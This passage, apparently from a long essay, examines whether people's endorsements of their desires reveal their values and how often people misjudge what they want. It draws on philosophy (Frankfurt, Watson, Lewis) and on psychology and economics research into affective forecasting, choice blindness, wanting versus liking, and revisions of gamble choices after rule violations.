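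Metapreferences can also come from other people. Ana may have absorbed her wish to study from hearing her family repeat it. Watson described a person who was raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, and who remains averse to it despite no longer seeing any reason to stay married. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. Watson argued that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it, and that a person can judge that their appetites are right and their conscience is wrong.

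One essayist uses the term "preference inversion" for an extreme form of this, in which people claim to want something because others have pressured them out of wanting the opposite. For example, someone who learned in childhood that sex is shameful may sincerely wish to have no sexual desires. The essayist thought most people, on reflection, would rather satisfy the preferences they were pressured to give up.

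A critic answered with the example of sweets. Adults pressure children not to eat too many, and children experience this as coercion. The critic once decided to eat as many as he liked and found them disgusting except in small amounts or during long exercise. He thought the adults had known something he hadn't yet learned. The essayist conceded that some pressure passes on real knowledge, and suggested asking whether it helps people achieve their other goals or leaves them with a lasting inner conflict. Ana's conflict has lasted for years, which counts against her family's influence, though a student who values surgery and finds anatomy dull might have the same conflict.

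Frankfurt denied that the origin of an attitude matters. He said that people take responsibility for their character by what they now accept in themselves, not by having produced it. This must be partly right, since nobody chooses their first values. If Ana learns how she came to want surgery and still wants to want it, the family history is no objection. But her acceptance counts for much less if she has never looked into where the wish came from, or if the same pressure that produced it would make her feel guilty for questioning it.

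### Endorsement as part of what "value" means

The best defence of metapreferences is that valuing something is, at least in part, approving of wanting it. On this view, asking where metapreferences get their authority over Ana's values would be like asking why bachelors should be unmarried.

David Lewis took this position in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He asked whether valuing is a feeling, a belief or a desire, and concluded that it is a desire of a special kind. It can't be just any desire, because an addict like Frankfurt's unwilling one may desire his high and place no value on it. Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. (What is *good* for people was a further question for him, which he answered by asking what they would value if they could vividly imagine it.)

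On this definition, Ana values studying, whatever she does in the evenings. But the definition seems too broad. Frankfurt's doctor wants to share his patients' craving, so he desires to desire the drug, but he doesn't value the drug at all. Ana might want to enjoy anatomy only because her evenings would then be less miserable. A defender can exclude these cases by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake. But if Ana wants the desire for surgery for its own sake, it is usually because she thinks surgery is worth desiring, and then Watson seems right that the judgement comes first.

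Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain for AI safety research, was the reader who raised the case of the person who stays in bed after the alarm. In his discussion with Wentworth, he offered a different version, suggesting that people call something a value when it motivates them and the thought of themselves doing it motivates them too. The feeling of the pillow motivates the person to stay in bed, but the thought of themselves lying there while the train leaves does not, so they desire to stay in bed but do not value it.

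Byrnes supported the distinction with two examples. If his nose itched, he would be happy for an AI to stop the itch instead of scratching it, but if he really wanted children, he would not be happy for the AI to remove that want. Frankfurt made the same distinction in his remarks about the crumb: people are willing to lose a mere desire but want to keep a desire for something they care about. Byrnes and Frankfurt started from very different places, which suggests that the distinction is real, whichever kind of desire deserves the word "value".

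Ana values studying by Lewis's definition but not by Byrnes's, because she likes to picture herself studying but studying itself does not motivate her on most evenings. Since Byrnes requires both conditions, a pleasant self-image alone does not count as a value. That matters because other people's expectations shape our self-images. Velleman objected to Frankfurt that people who identify with some of their motives are mistaking an ideal picture of themselves for the whole. Peeters gives the example of a jealous pupil who decides that he "really" wants to congratulate his rival, when he actually wants to look like a good sport.

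Wentworth agreed that this sort of self-reflection is "a pretty big central part of values", but he treated self-approval as just one piece of evidence about what a person values. In his view, the brain treats feelings of reward as effects of its values. If a person values something highly, the brain expects reward from the thing itself, from the idea of doing it, and perhaps from the approval of friends. When only some of these are rewarding, the brain takes this as a sign that something may be distorting one of them. A heroin user who enjoys the drug but recoils from the thought of taking it has reason to suspect that the drug is producing the pleasure without his valuing it. Approval can also be the misleading signal, as when a person's friends approve of something that isn't good for that person.

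This answer explains why endorsement usually deserves respect, since people's opinions of their own desires often draw on long experience. It also explains how endorsement could be wrong in Emily's case and suspect in Ana's. On this account, a borrowed metapreference gives no way to distinguish one possibility from the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 200 students much like Ana value surgery, and that 30 of those who value it avoid studying, as do 70 of those who don't. If their families have put little pressure on them, perhaps 80 per cent of the 30 wish they wanted to study, but only 20 per cent of the 70. Of the students who avoid studying but wish they wanted to, 24 then value surgery and 14 don't, so someone in Ana's position has a 63 per cent chance of valuing it. If strong family pressure raises the 20 per cent to 60, the 14 become 42 and her chance falls to 36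 per cent, even though her wish could be just as sincere and strong.

Byrnes accepted that people reason about their rewards in the way Wentworth described, but he objected that a plan can seem appealing when a person thinks about it one way and unappealing when they think about it another way, and that Wentworth had not said which should win. This objection is serious because, in the heroin case, the brain needs a reason to distrust the pleasure and not the disapproval. Counting signals doesn't help the Sandra whose friends all use heroin, because their approval and her own wish outnumber her aversion. Something has to make one signal more reliable than another, and if the reason for distrusting pleasure is always that the person disapproves of it, then self-approval is deciding which signals to trust instead of being weighed as one of them.

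Treating endorsement as evidence also assumes that the value was there beforehand. *Verdictive Organization of Desire*, a philosophy paper on how desires get their strength, gives a reason to doubt this. A desire's strength can mean how much it moves a person to act or how intensely the person feels it, and the paper argues that there can be no settled answer about which of two desires is stronger. It also argues that how people see themselves is partly self-fulfilling. If it is unsettled whether Ana cares more about surgery or about free evenings, deciding that she is a future surgeon might help to settle it, and her decision would then be neither a discovery nor a mistake. But such decisions have limits, since Emily thought of herself as a chemist for years and was still miserable in the laboratory.

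## How often are people wrong about what they want?

Arpaly's chemistry student and Ana are imaginary, but Wentworth's claim is about real people. Nobody can test it directly without first knowing what those people actually value. Psychologists and economists have instead studied whether people can predict their own feelings, know why they chose something, enjoy what they pursue, and end up glad of their big decisions. People do badly at some of these, but not every error they make is about their values.

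### Forecasting feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared people's forecasts with later reports of happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. They first surveyed 571 psychology students at the University of Texas. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers then wrote to current and former assistant professors at the same university about tenure, a permanent post. Third, they questioned 57 voters outside a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later.

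| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship, first six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Break-up, first two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Getting tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failing to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Defeat of one's candidate, after a month | 4.07 | 5.33 |

People greatly overestimated how much losses would reduce their happiness. Students who had been through a break-up in the past two months were about as happy as those who had never had one. Across the three studies, the average error was moderate for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 would mean no error) and close to zero for good ones.

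The tenure result is shaky, because only seven of the people who replied had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The first two studies also compared different groups. As Gilbert and colleagues pointed out, the professors who would mind failure most may work hardest to avoid it, so those who fail may be the ones who care least. The election study avoided this problem by following the same voters, but it was small.

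These people were wrong about how a loss would affect their happiness, but not about which outcome they would prefer. In *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, Coleman (2022) concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Ana might be right that she would rather become a surgeon than fail, and still overestimate how miserable failure would make her. That mistake could keep her in medicine for years without being a mistake about what she values.

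Coleman also describes students who were about to move into dormitories where they would live for three years. They predicted the buildings would affect their happiness more than the people they lived with, because the buildings differed more than the people did. But when researchers asked them directly, they said the people mattered more. They already knew what mattered to them but didn't use that knowledge in their forecasts.

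Other people are wrong about what the thing they want is like, as Ana might be about a surgeon's job. A commenter on *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought*, a post Wentworth co-wrote, discussed escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. The commenter held that trying the dish would show people what it is like to eat, not what they value.

If people were often badly wrong about what they want, getting it should often disappoint them. Sometimes it does. Professors were less happy in their first five years of tenure than their junior colleagues expected to be in theirs. Coleman reports that kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, and a year later they put the improvement at 15. But a 15-point improvement is still worth having, and the new couples in Texas were as happy as the single students had predicted.

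Averages like these don't show how many people were wrong. If half the students overestimated the joys of a relationship and the other half underestimated them, the average forecast could still be right. Testing Wentworth's claim requires counting how many people were wrong, or on how many occasions.

### Why hindsight is weak evidence

Gilbert and colleagues argued that losses hurt less than people expect because people have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits such as rationalizing and finding fault with whatever they have lost. It usually works without their noticing, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Supporters of the losing candidate in Texas did not expect to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, but within a month they did, before he had even taken office.

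This is a problem for Wentworth, who relied on hindsight as evidence. Gilbert and colleagues list, as a typical product of the psychological immune system, "four good reasons why one didn't really want to win the lottery". Suppose Ana fails to get a place to train as a surgeon, and two years later says she never really wanted one. She may have discovered this about herself, or she may have valued surgery very much and talked herself out of it. She would sincerely say the same thing in either case, because rationalizing works best on people who don't notice they are doing it.

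Ana's memory may be unreliable too. After their operations, the kidney patients recalled a much lower quality of life before surgery than they had reported at the time. If Ana has similarly forgotten how much she enjoyed her first weeks on a surgical ward, she will find it easy to believe she was never suited to it.

The difficulty is smaller for people who got what they were after and then found they didn't want it, since they have no loss to explain away. A surgeon who qualifies and hates the work is better evidence for Wentworth's claim than a student who never qualified and feels fine about it. But the forecasts in these studies were most accurate for gains.

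### Did people understand the question?

Part of the forecasting error may come from how researchers ask. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Researchers later ask them how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people who have just imagined an event take the first question to be about that event. If so, they predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general.

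Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how they would feel a few days after an Obama victory. Some predicted their general happiness and others their happiness about the result, and the two groups made almost the same predictions. After the election, McCain supporters who rated their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were as unhappy as they had predicted.

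The correlation between the happiness students predicted and the happiness they experienced was 0.89 when the later question was about the result, and 0.30 when it was about happiness in general. The first figure somewhat overstates how well the students knew themselves, because it pools supporters of both candidates, and people need little self-knowledge to predict that they will be happier about the result if their candidate wins.

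Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood the general question. At least three-quarters had thought it was about the election. In another study, students predicted their reaction to an exam grade, and some first answered two short questions that made clear what "in general" meant. These students still overestimated how bad a disappointing grade would make them feel, but only by a third as much as the others, and that remaining error looks real.

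The same team also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured the gap between predicted and reported feelings in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The gap was 0.80 when people reported their general feelings after a delay, 0.37 when they reported their feelings about the event after a delay, and about zero when they reported those feelings immediately.

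Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had worked on the 1998 studies, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified and miscoded others, and combined conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the zero to 0.50 (0.35 without the disputed studies).

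Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded only the studies that suited them. They also noted that the 0.37 and the zero each came from just seven studies, so a few coding decisions could change either figure a lot. On either side's coding, they said, people's predictions were still least accurate when they reported their general feelings after a delay.

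They also reran one of the 1998 experiments, in which people read about a child's death. Readers of a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different. But people who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the story was averaged 3.41, and people who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So they reproduced the original result only when something had drawn the readers' attention away from the death.

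The two sides disagree about how well people predict their feelings about an event, but they agree that people overestimate its effect on their general mood. Heather Lench, one of Wilson and Gilbert's critics, later led research that found most voters made this mistake about the 2020 presidential election, according to PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*.

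General mood is probably the wrong measure of what people value. Levine and colleagues mention people who kept electronic diaries of their feelings in the months before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday mood was no different afterwards, yet when researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. They clearly cared about the attacks, even though their everyday mood didn't show it. Likewise, if Ana leaves medicine and is cheerful a year later, that is little evidence that she didn't value surgery, and how she feels when she passes the hospital is a better guide.

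*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) goes beyond moods to test whether people can predict changes in their lasting psychological traits. Someone who predicted these changes perfectly could still be wrong about what they value now.

### Defending a choice they never made

People also get their own choices wrong, sometimes within seconds. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden reported this in a 2005 paper in *Science*, "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task". They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

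Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13 per cent of the time. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that their original choice did not have. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

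Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate how far they agreed with twelve statements in a survey on a clipboard. One statement was about whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a strip of paper with two of the statements on it came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers.

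Sixty-nine per cent of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals of their answers. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

The Lund group has replicated the effect with jams, teas and voters' views on policy, and other laboratories have found it too. In the jam study, fewer than half of the tasters noticed a swap even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

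What were these people wrong about? In the first experiment they were wrong about which photograph they had picked, and so about their reasons for picking it. They may have been perfectly right when they chose. Choosing the prettier of two strangers also matters so little that nobody has much cause to remember the result. The survey comes closer to Wentworth's subject, because opinions about surveillance usually draw on things people value, such as privacy or safety. A person who sincerely defends both answers within ten minutes must be mistaken on at least one occasion, if there was a settled opinion to be mistaken about. (Some psychologists take such results to show that people make up many of their preferences on the spot.)

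When Ana explains why she wants to be a surgeon, her explanation may sound thoughtful and still have little connection with whatever made her choose medicine. A friend who suspects she is mistaken can't settle the question by judging how good her reasons are, since people also give bad reasons for things they value.

### Wanting without liking

Like their explanations, people's behaviour can be an unreliable guide to what they value. Ana watches television every evening, but that doesn't prove she values it. One reason is that the brain has partly separate systems for making an animal pursue a reward and for making it enjoy the reward after getting it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan who has studied this for decades, calls the first "wanting" and the second "liking", with quotation marks because neither has to be conscious.

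Berridge's evidence began with a 1989 experiment in which he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine-releasing connections in a part of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by tube. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do, which is the usual sign of enjoyment in rats. Later work found that mice whose genes left them with extra dopamine ran faster towards a sweet treat than ordinary mice, but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

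A small human study by Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) gives similar evidence. Five former heroin users could earn an injection by pressing a lever about three thousand times. They kept pressing for a dose of morphine so low that they could not tell its effects from those of salt water, but they did not keep pressing for salt water. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson built a theory of addiction on this separation between "wanting" and pleasure, in which drugs make the "wanting" system more and more sensitive while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

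People can therefore pursue things they don't value. Ana may reach for the remote control every evening out of something like Berridge's "wanting", and neither enjoy the programmes much nor care about them. Liking can also differ from valuing. She could enjoy every programme and still regard the evening as wasted, and she could value a career that involves years of tedious anatomy.

Wentworth takes the finding to explain how people could be misled, since someone who infers what they value from what they keep chasing will sometimes get it wrong. But the finding doesn't show that people usually make this inference. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, chases the drug while knowing that he doesn't value it. The clearest human cases of "wanting" without "liking" are addictions, and no one has counted how many everyday wants resemble them.

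### Letting a coin decide

Most of these experiments involve small stakes or imagined events. The economist Steven Levitt ran an experiment that included major decisions. "Heads or Tails" (2021) describes his website, where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin. They were deciding such things as whether to grow a beard, quit a job or leave a partner. Over about a year people tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

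The people who made a big change were happier than those who didn't, but this is weak evidence that the change made them happier, because people may change when their prospects are good. Levitt's use of a coin toss avoids this problem, since chance decided who was advised to change. On important questions, people whose toss favored change were much more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss favored no change. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about changing their lives.

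The sample was unusual because it consisted of people willing to toss a coin over their marriage and answer surveys about it afterwards. Many didn't answer, and those who had made a change and were glad of it may have been more likely to reply. Levitt also surveyed friends and relatives whom the participants had named, which partly guards against participants claiming to be happier than they were. The participants were also undecided at the start, so the result doesn't extend to people who feel sure that they want to stay.

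Levitt's data show that some undecided people were leaning toward the wrong choice, if happiness is the test, but not whether they were wrong about what they valued. The 1998 studies found that people overestimate how bad a loss will make them feel, and leaving a job or a partner is a loss. Levitt's participants could have known exactly what they valued and stayed because they dreaded a misery that wouldn't have lasted. The same is true of Ana, who could well have used the site. If she had, and had left medicine and been happier, she might have been wrong about wanting to be a surgeon, or she might only have overestimated how bad leaving would feel.

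### Choosing less happiness on purpose

Happiness may be the wrong test of whether people know what they want. In "What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?" (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to more than 2,600 people and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and left time for only six.

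About 83 per cent of the time, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions followed a pattern, in that more people said they would choose the better-paid job than thought it would make them happier. Expected differences in sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices, even after the researchers allowed for expected happiness.

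These choices were imaginary and had no consequences. But the same four economists later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospitals in the system that would decide where they trained. "Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?" (2014) compared these rankings with the students' forecasts of how happy they would be at each hospital. The students traded off features such as prestige quite differently in their rankings than in their forecasts.

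None of these people was necessarily mistaken. A medical student may know that a famous hospital will make her miserable and choose it for her career, and a father may take the job with less sleep to pay for his children's education. If they value those things, they were right about their values when they chose, and a researcher who measured only their happiness would record an error they hadn't made. Similarly, some of the people who stayed in Levitt's study may have been less happy but kept a promise that mattered more to them.

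The gap doesn't show they were right, either. Someone who chooses the higher salary may have absorbed other people's opinion of money, much as Ana may have absorbed her family's opinion of surgery. The respondents knew they were giving up happiness, but they could still have been wrong about whether they valued what they were getting in return.

### How far this supports Wentworth

The best case for Wentworth's claim that people are often wrong about their values is indirect. These studies cover much of the evidence people use to estimate what they value. Ana, for example, imagines how she would feel as a surgeon or a dropout, considers her own reasons, and looks at how she spends her time. Each of these can mislead her, and she usually can't tell when it does, so it would be surprising if people's estimates of their values were always accurate.

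How wrong they are is less clear. In most of the forecasting errors, people know which outcome they would prefer but exaggerate how much difference it will make to them. "Egregiously wrong" suggests something worse, such as spending ten years on a career one doesn't care about. The moral survey is the only one of these studies in which people took both sides of a question, and answering a survey in a park is very different from choosing a career.

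These studies don't show that such errors cause *most* of the inconsistency people notice in themselves, because the researchers didn't collect people's inner conflicts and trace each to its cause. Benjamin and colleagues also found conflicts between choice and expected happiness, which people can have while knowing what they are giving up and why. The results would look much the same whether mistakes about values caused a tenth of people's inner conflicts or nine-tenths.

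It still makes sense for Ana to check her forecasts and her reasons before she treats her conflict as a clash between things she values. Checking takes little effort, and people are wrong about their forecasts and reasons often enough to justify it. She could talk to surgeons in their second year of practice, who can report how the work feels now, instead of relying on what she imagines or on what people who left medicine long ago remember.

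## When people see that their choices conflict, what do they change?

In another group of experiments, mostly about gambles, researchers look for a contradiction in someone's choices, show it to them, and ask them to settle it, which the studies of happiness and choice blindness did not do. The researchers then record whether the person changes a choice, gives up the principle that the choices broke, or leaves both as they are.

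These experiments let people say for themselves where the error lies. Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, so they are reluctant to say that anyone has chosen wrongly. Kirby Nielsen, a Caltech economist who ran one of the experiments, told the university that it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who has picked apples that they actually like oranges more. The claim is more plausible when the person makes it after reconsidering the choice.

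### Two rules and a famous violation

One rule that people break is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Suppose A is a 30 per cent chance of $20, B is a 40 per cent chance of $16 and C is a 50 per cent chance of $13. Someone who picks the bigger prize when the chances are close, and the better chance when they are far apart, will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Each choice makes sense alone, but for every gamble there is another that the person prefers.

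The independence axiom is harder to grasp. It says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to it in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives his two choices in millions of francs, and they are easiest to compare as a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

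| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais expected very prudent people to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which violates independence. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, and apart from those tickets the two choices are identical. Let u(100) and u(500) be how much the two sums are worth to someone, with nothing worth 0. Taking the safe option in the first choice means that 0.11 × u(100) is larger than 0.10 × u(500), but taking the risky option in the second means that it is smaller.

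Leonard Savage, an American statistician, was working on a theory of rational choice that ruled out this pattern. When he first faced Allais's problem, his choices violated his own theory, and he then convinced himself that he had made an error (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his explanation that preferences are subjective, so in one important sense they can't be in error, "but in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

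Allais saw no error in choosing this way. The safe option in the first choice makes a person rich for certain, and a prudent person may reasonably refuse to trade that for a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Neither option in the second choice is certain to pay, so this reason for caution does not apply there. Mongin argues that Allais meant his argument as a claim about what a rational person may choose, although later economists mostly treated it as a finding about how people do choose. Savage and Allais disagreed about the same pair of answers, much as Ana's two friends disagree about her evenings.

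### Reading the arguments

In "Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates" (1968), Kenneth MacCrimmon tested whether experienced decision-makers would side with the independence axiom or with Allais. He gave business executives a version of Allais's problem phrased as a financial decision. According to Mongin, each executive made a choice and then received two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One obeyed independence and argued for it, while the other made Allais's choices and defended the appeal of certainty. The executives wrote down which answer they preferred and why, then repeated the process with small variations. Finally, they discussed the competing reasons in a face-to-face interview.

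In the interviews, the executives moved towards independence. MacCrimmon did not say how many of those who moved ended up with choices that matched their reasons, so some may have been persuaded and others may have gone along with the interviewer. An interviewer who checks that people have understood a rule can easily sound as if he is recommending it.

That worry led the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky to replace the interview with a second round of choices in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). Before choosing again, participants who had violated independence read an argument for it in Savage's style, and those who had obeyed it read an argument against it in Allais's style. Of the 29 participants, 17 then made Allais's choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that few people changed their answers, so most of the 17 had probably read the argument for independence and still violated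 it. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but the violations have since persisted in a larger test with real money.

Slovic and Tversky then asked other people to rate the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, yet the choices mostly followed the independence axiom. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile this with their earlier result and drew no overall conclusion. The order in which people see the arguments and the gambles seems to matter, which makes it harder to identify a settled preference.

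Another experiment from 1974, by Moskowitz, let participants discuss the arguments with each other. They moved towards the standard theory, but a significant proportion kept to Allais's choices. In all three studies, people saw the case for independence only as it applied to particular gambles, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to follow it in general.

### Picking the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The screen showed each rule with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. If a participant picked a rule, the computer applied it for them. For example, a participant who picked transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. A participant who turned the rule down would make that last choice themselves. Any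 of these decisions might determine a participant's pay, which gave people a reason not to pick a rule just because it sounded good.

Between 82 and 90 per cent of the students picked each of six standard rules. To see how many would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about one in ten picked these.

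The students then made 33 choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because earlier participants often broke the rules when making them. Picking a rule did not make students more likely to follow it. They broke the rules they had picked 30 per cent of the time and the rules they had turned down 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. One rule was simply to give the same answer each time the same question came up, and 46 per cent of those who had picked it broke it.

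Finally, the screen showed students each violation next to the rule, along with the choice that would have followed the rule. Students could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the results as percentages of violations, not of people, and includes a later online version with 500 participants. In the few remaining cases, people either changed a choice and dropped the rule, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

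| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
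| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

When students in the laboratory made their choices and rules agree, they usually changed the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the rules are mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim this of violations in general. Students changed their choices in 47 per cent of violations overall, but that figure depends heavily on which questions they were asked. About two-fifths of the violations involved a single rule, which says to take the gamble with the better chances of winning more, and students changed their choices in only 29 per cent of those cases.

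The conclusion looks sound for transitivity, since two-thirds of violations ended with a corrected choice and nobody changed a choice to fit the opposite rule. It is much weaker for independence, because people in the laboratory revised towards independence only somewhat more often than towards its opposite, and people online did both equally often. Hardly anyone can favour the opposite of independence after careful thought, so revisions towards it probably come from confusion, haste or a willingness to go along with whatever rule is on the screen. The same causes could explain many of the revisions towards independence. The comparison is a little unfair, because online participants who understood the instructions less well were also more likely to pick the opposite rule in the first place.

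The online participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average were about as likely to do one as the other (27 and 30 per cent). If careful thought usually led people to accept independence, the higher scorers should have changed their choices to fit it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, and mention that people may use a rule to help with hard choices. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found most troubling, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick.

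### Reconsidering without seeing a rule

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments. Some questions described the choice differently but were equivalent under the standard theory. When a student's answers to these questions differed, the researchers pointed this out and let the student reconsider. As Nielsen and Rehbeck explain, the researchers told students why their answers were inconsistent but never showed them the underlying rule.

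On average, the reconsidered choices fit almost all of the standard rules better than the original choices did. The exception involved regret. People who dread looking back on a bad choice may have a reason to break a rule, and if they care about avoiding regret, they have nothing to correct when they reconsider. The average doesn't show how many students revised their choices, and the money was imaginary.

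Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman told people even less. In their 2019 experiment, participants chose from ranges of risky options, as they might when dividing money between two investments, and later saw their decisions again and could revise them. The researchers did not show them a rule or use one to explain what was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck see a drawback in this, because someone who gives two different answers without knowing what connects them hasn't shown which one they favour. But they report that people often move towards the standard rules in all these kinds of experiment.

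### Which results separate the two views

Suppose a student in Ohio selects transitivity as a rule she wants to follow, makes choices between gambles that break it, and then changes one of those choices. On the metapreference view, her wish to have transitive preferences overrode one of those preferences. (Armstrong, too, counted the wish to be consistent as a metapreference.) On the mistake view, she had misjudged which gamble she preferred, and the rule helped her find the mistake. Both views predict what she did, so the 47 per cent result doesn't favour either, even though it is the clearest in these experiments.

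Both views can explain the 13 per cent of cases in which students dropped the rule. These cases are slightly harder for the metapreference view, at least if higher-order preferences always win. But a procedure like Armstrong's, which gives each preference a weight, can easily let a strong liking for one gamble outweigh a weak wish to follow a rule. A defender of the mistake view can say that these students had been wrong about how far they wanted the rule to apply.

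Refusing to revise is no more informative than revising. Someone who keeps both the rule and the violation may want an exception, as Allais would, or may be tired. In the laboratory, students left 31 per cent of violations unchanged the first time they met a conflict with a given rule and 40 per cent the last time, a difference that could be chance. In a version where turning down a rule cost a dollar, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. Some students may also not have understood. Those who had picked the rule about better chances of winning more left 49 per cent of their violations of it unchanged, and few of them can have had a principled reason for wanting less money.

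A revision is stronger evidence for the mistake view when the person hasn't seen the rule. If she looks at her old choice again and wants a different one, she probably isn't trying to obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. She seems to have found something wrong with the choice itself. Her second answer still has to be better in some respect, because people who waver at random also change their answers. But random wavering would leave the second set of choices as inconsistent as the first, so if people's choices generally become more consistent, that suggests they are correcting something.

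By this test, Breig and Feldman's design is better than Benjamin's. Telling students that their answers conflict invites them to act on a general wish to be consistent, even if they don't know which rule they broke. But Breig and Feldman's participants could also have brought such a wish with them, as Ana certainly would. If she went through a month of evenings in her diary and marked the ones she would spend differently, she would remember that she wishes she wanted to study.

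Some people may also have revised their choices to please the experimenter. This is a serious worry for MacCrimmon, who interviewed people about their reasons, but a smaller one for Slovic and Tversky, whose participants mostly ignored the advice they read. Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced the problem by confronting students with rules they had picked themselves and by making it equally acceptable to change the choice, drop the rule or do nothing. But they did not ask students to reconsider choices that already obeyed the rules, for fear of tiring them, so it is hard to know how many choices students would have changed simply because someone asked them to look again.

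The mistakes in these experiments may also differ from the mistakes about one's own values that concern Wentworth. A student who takes the worse of two gambles knows that she likes money. She has misjudged which gamble is better or misread the screen, so her choice hardly tests her beliefs about what she values. The retirement questions come a little closer to testing such beliefs, because how much someone minds risk or regret is partly a matter of what they value.

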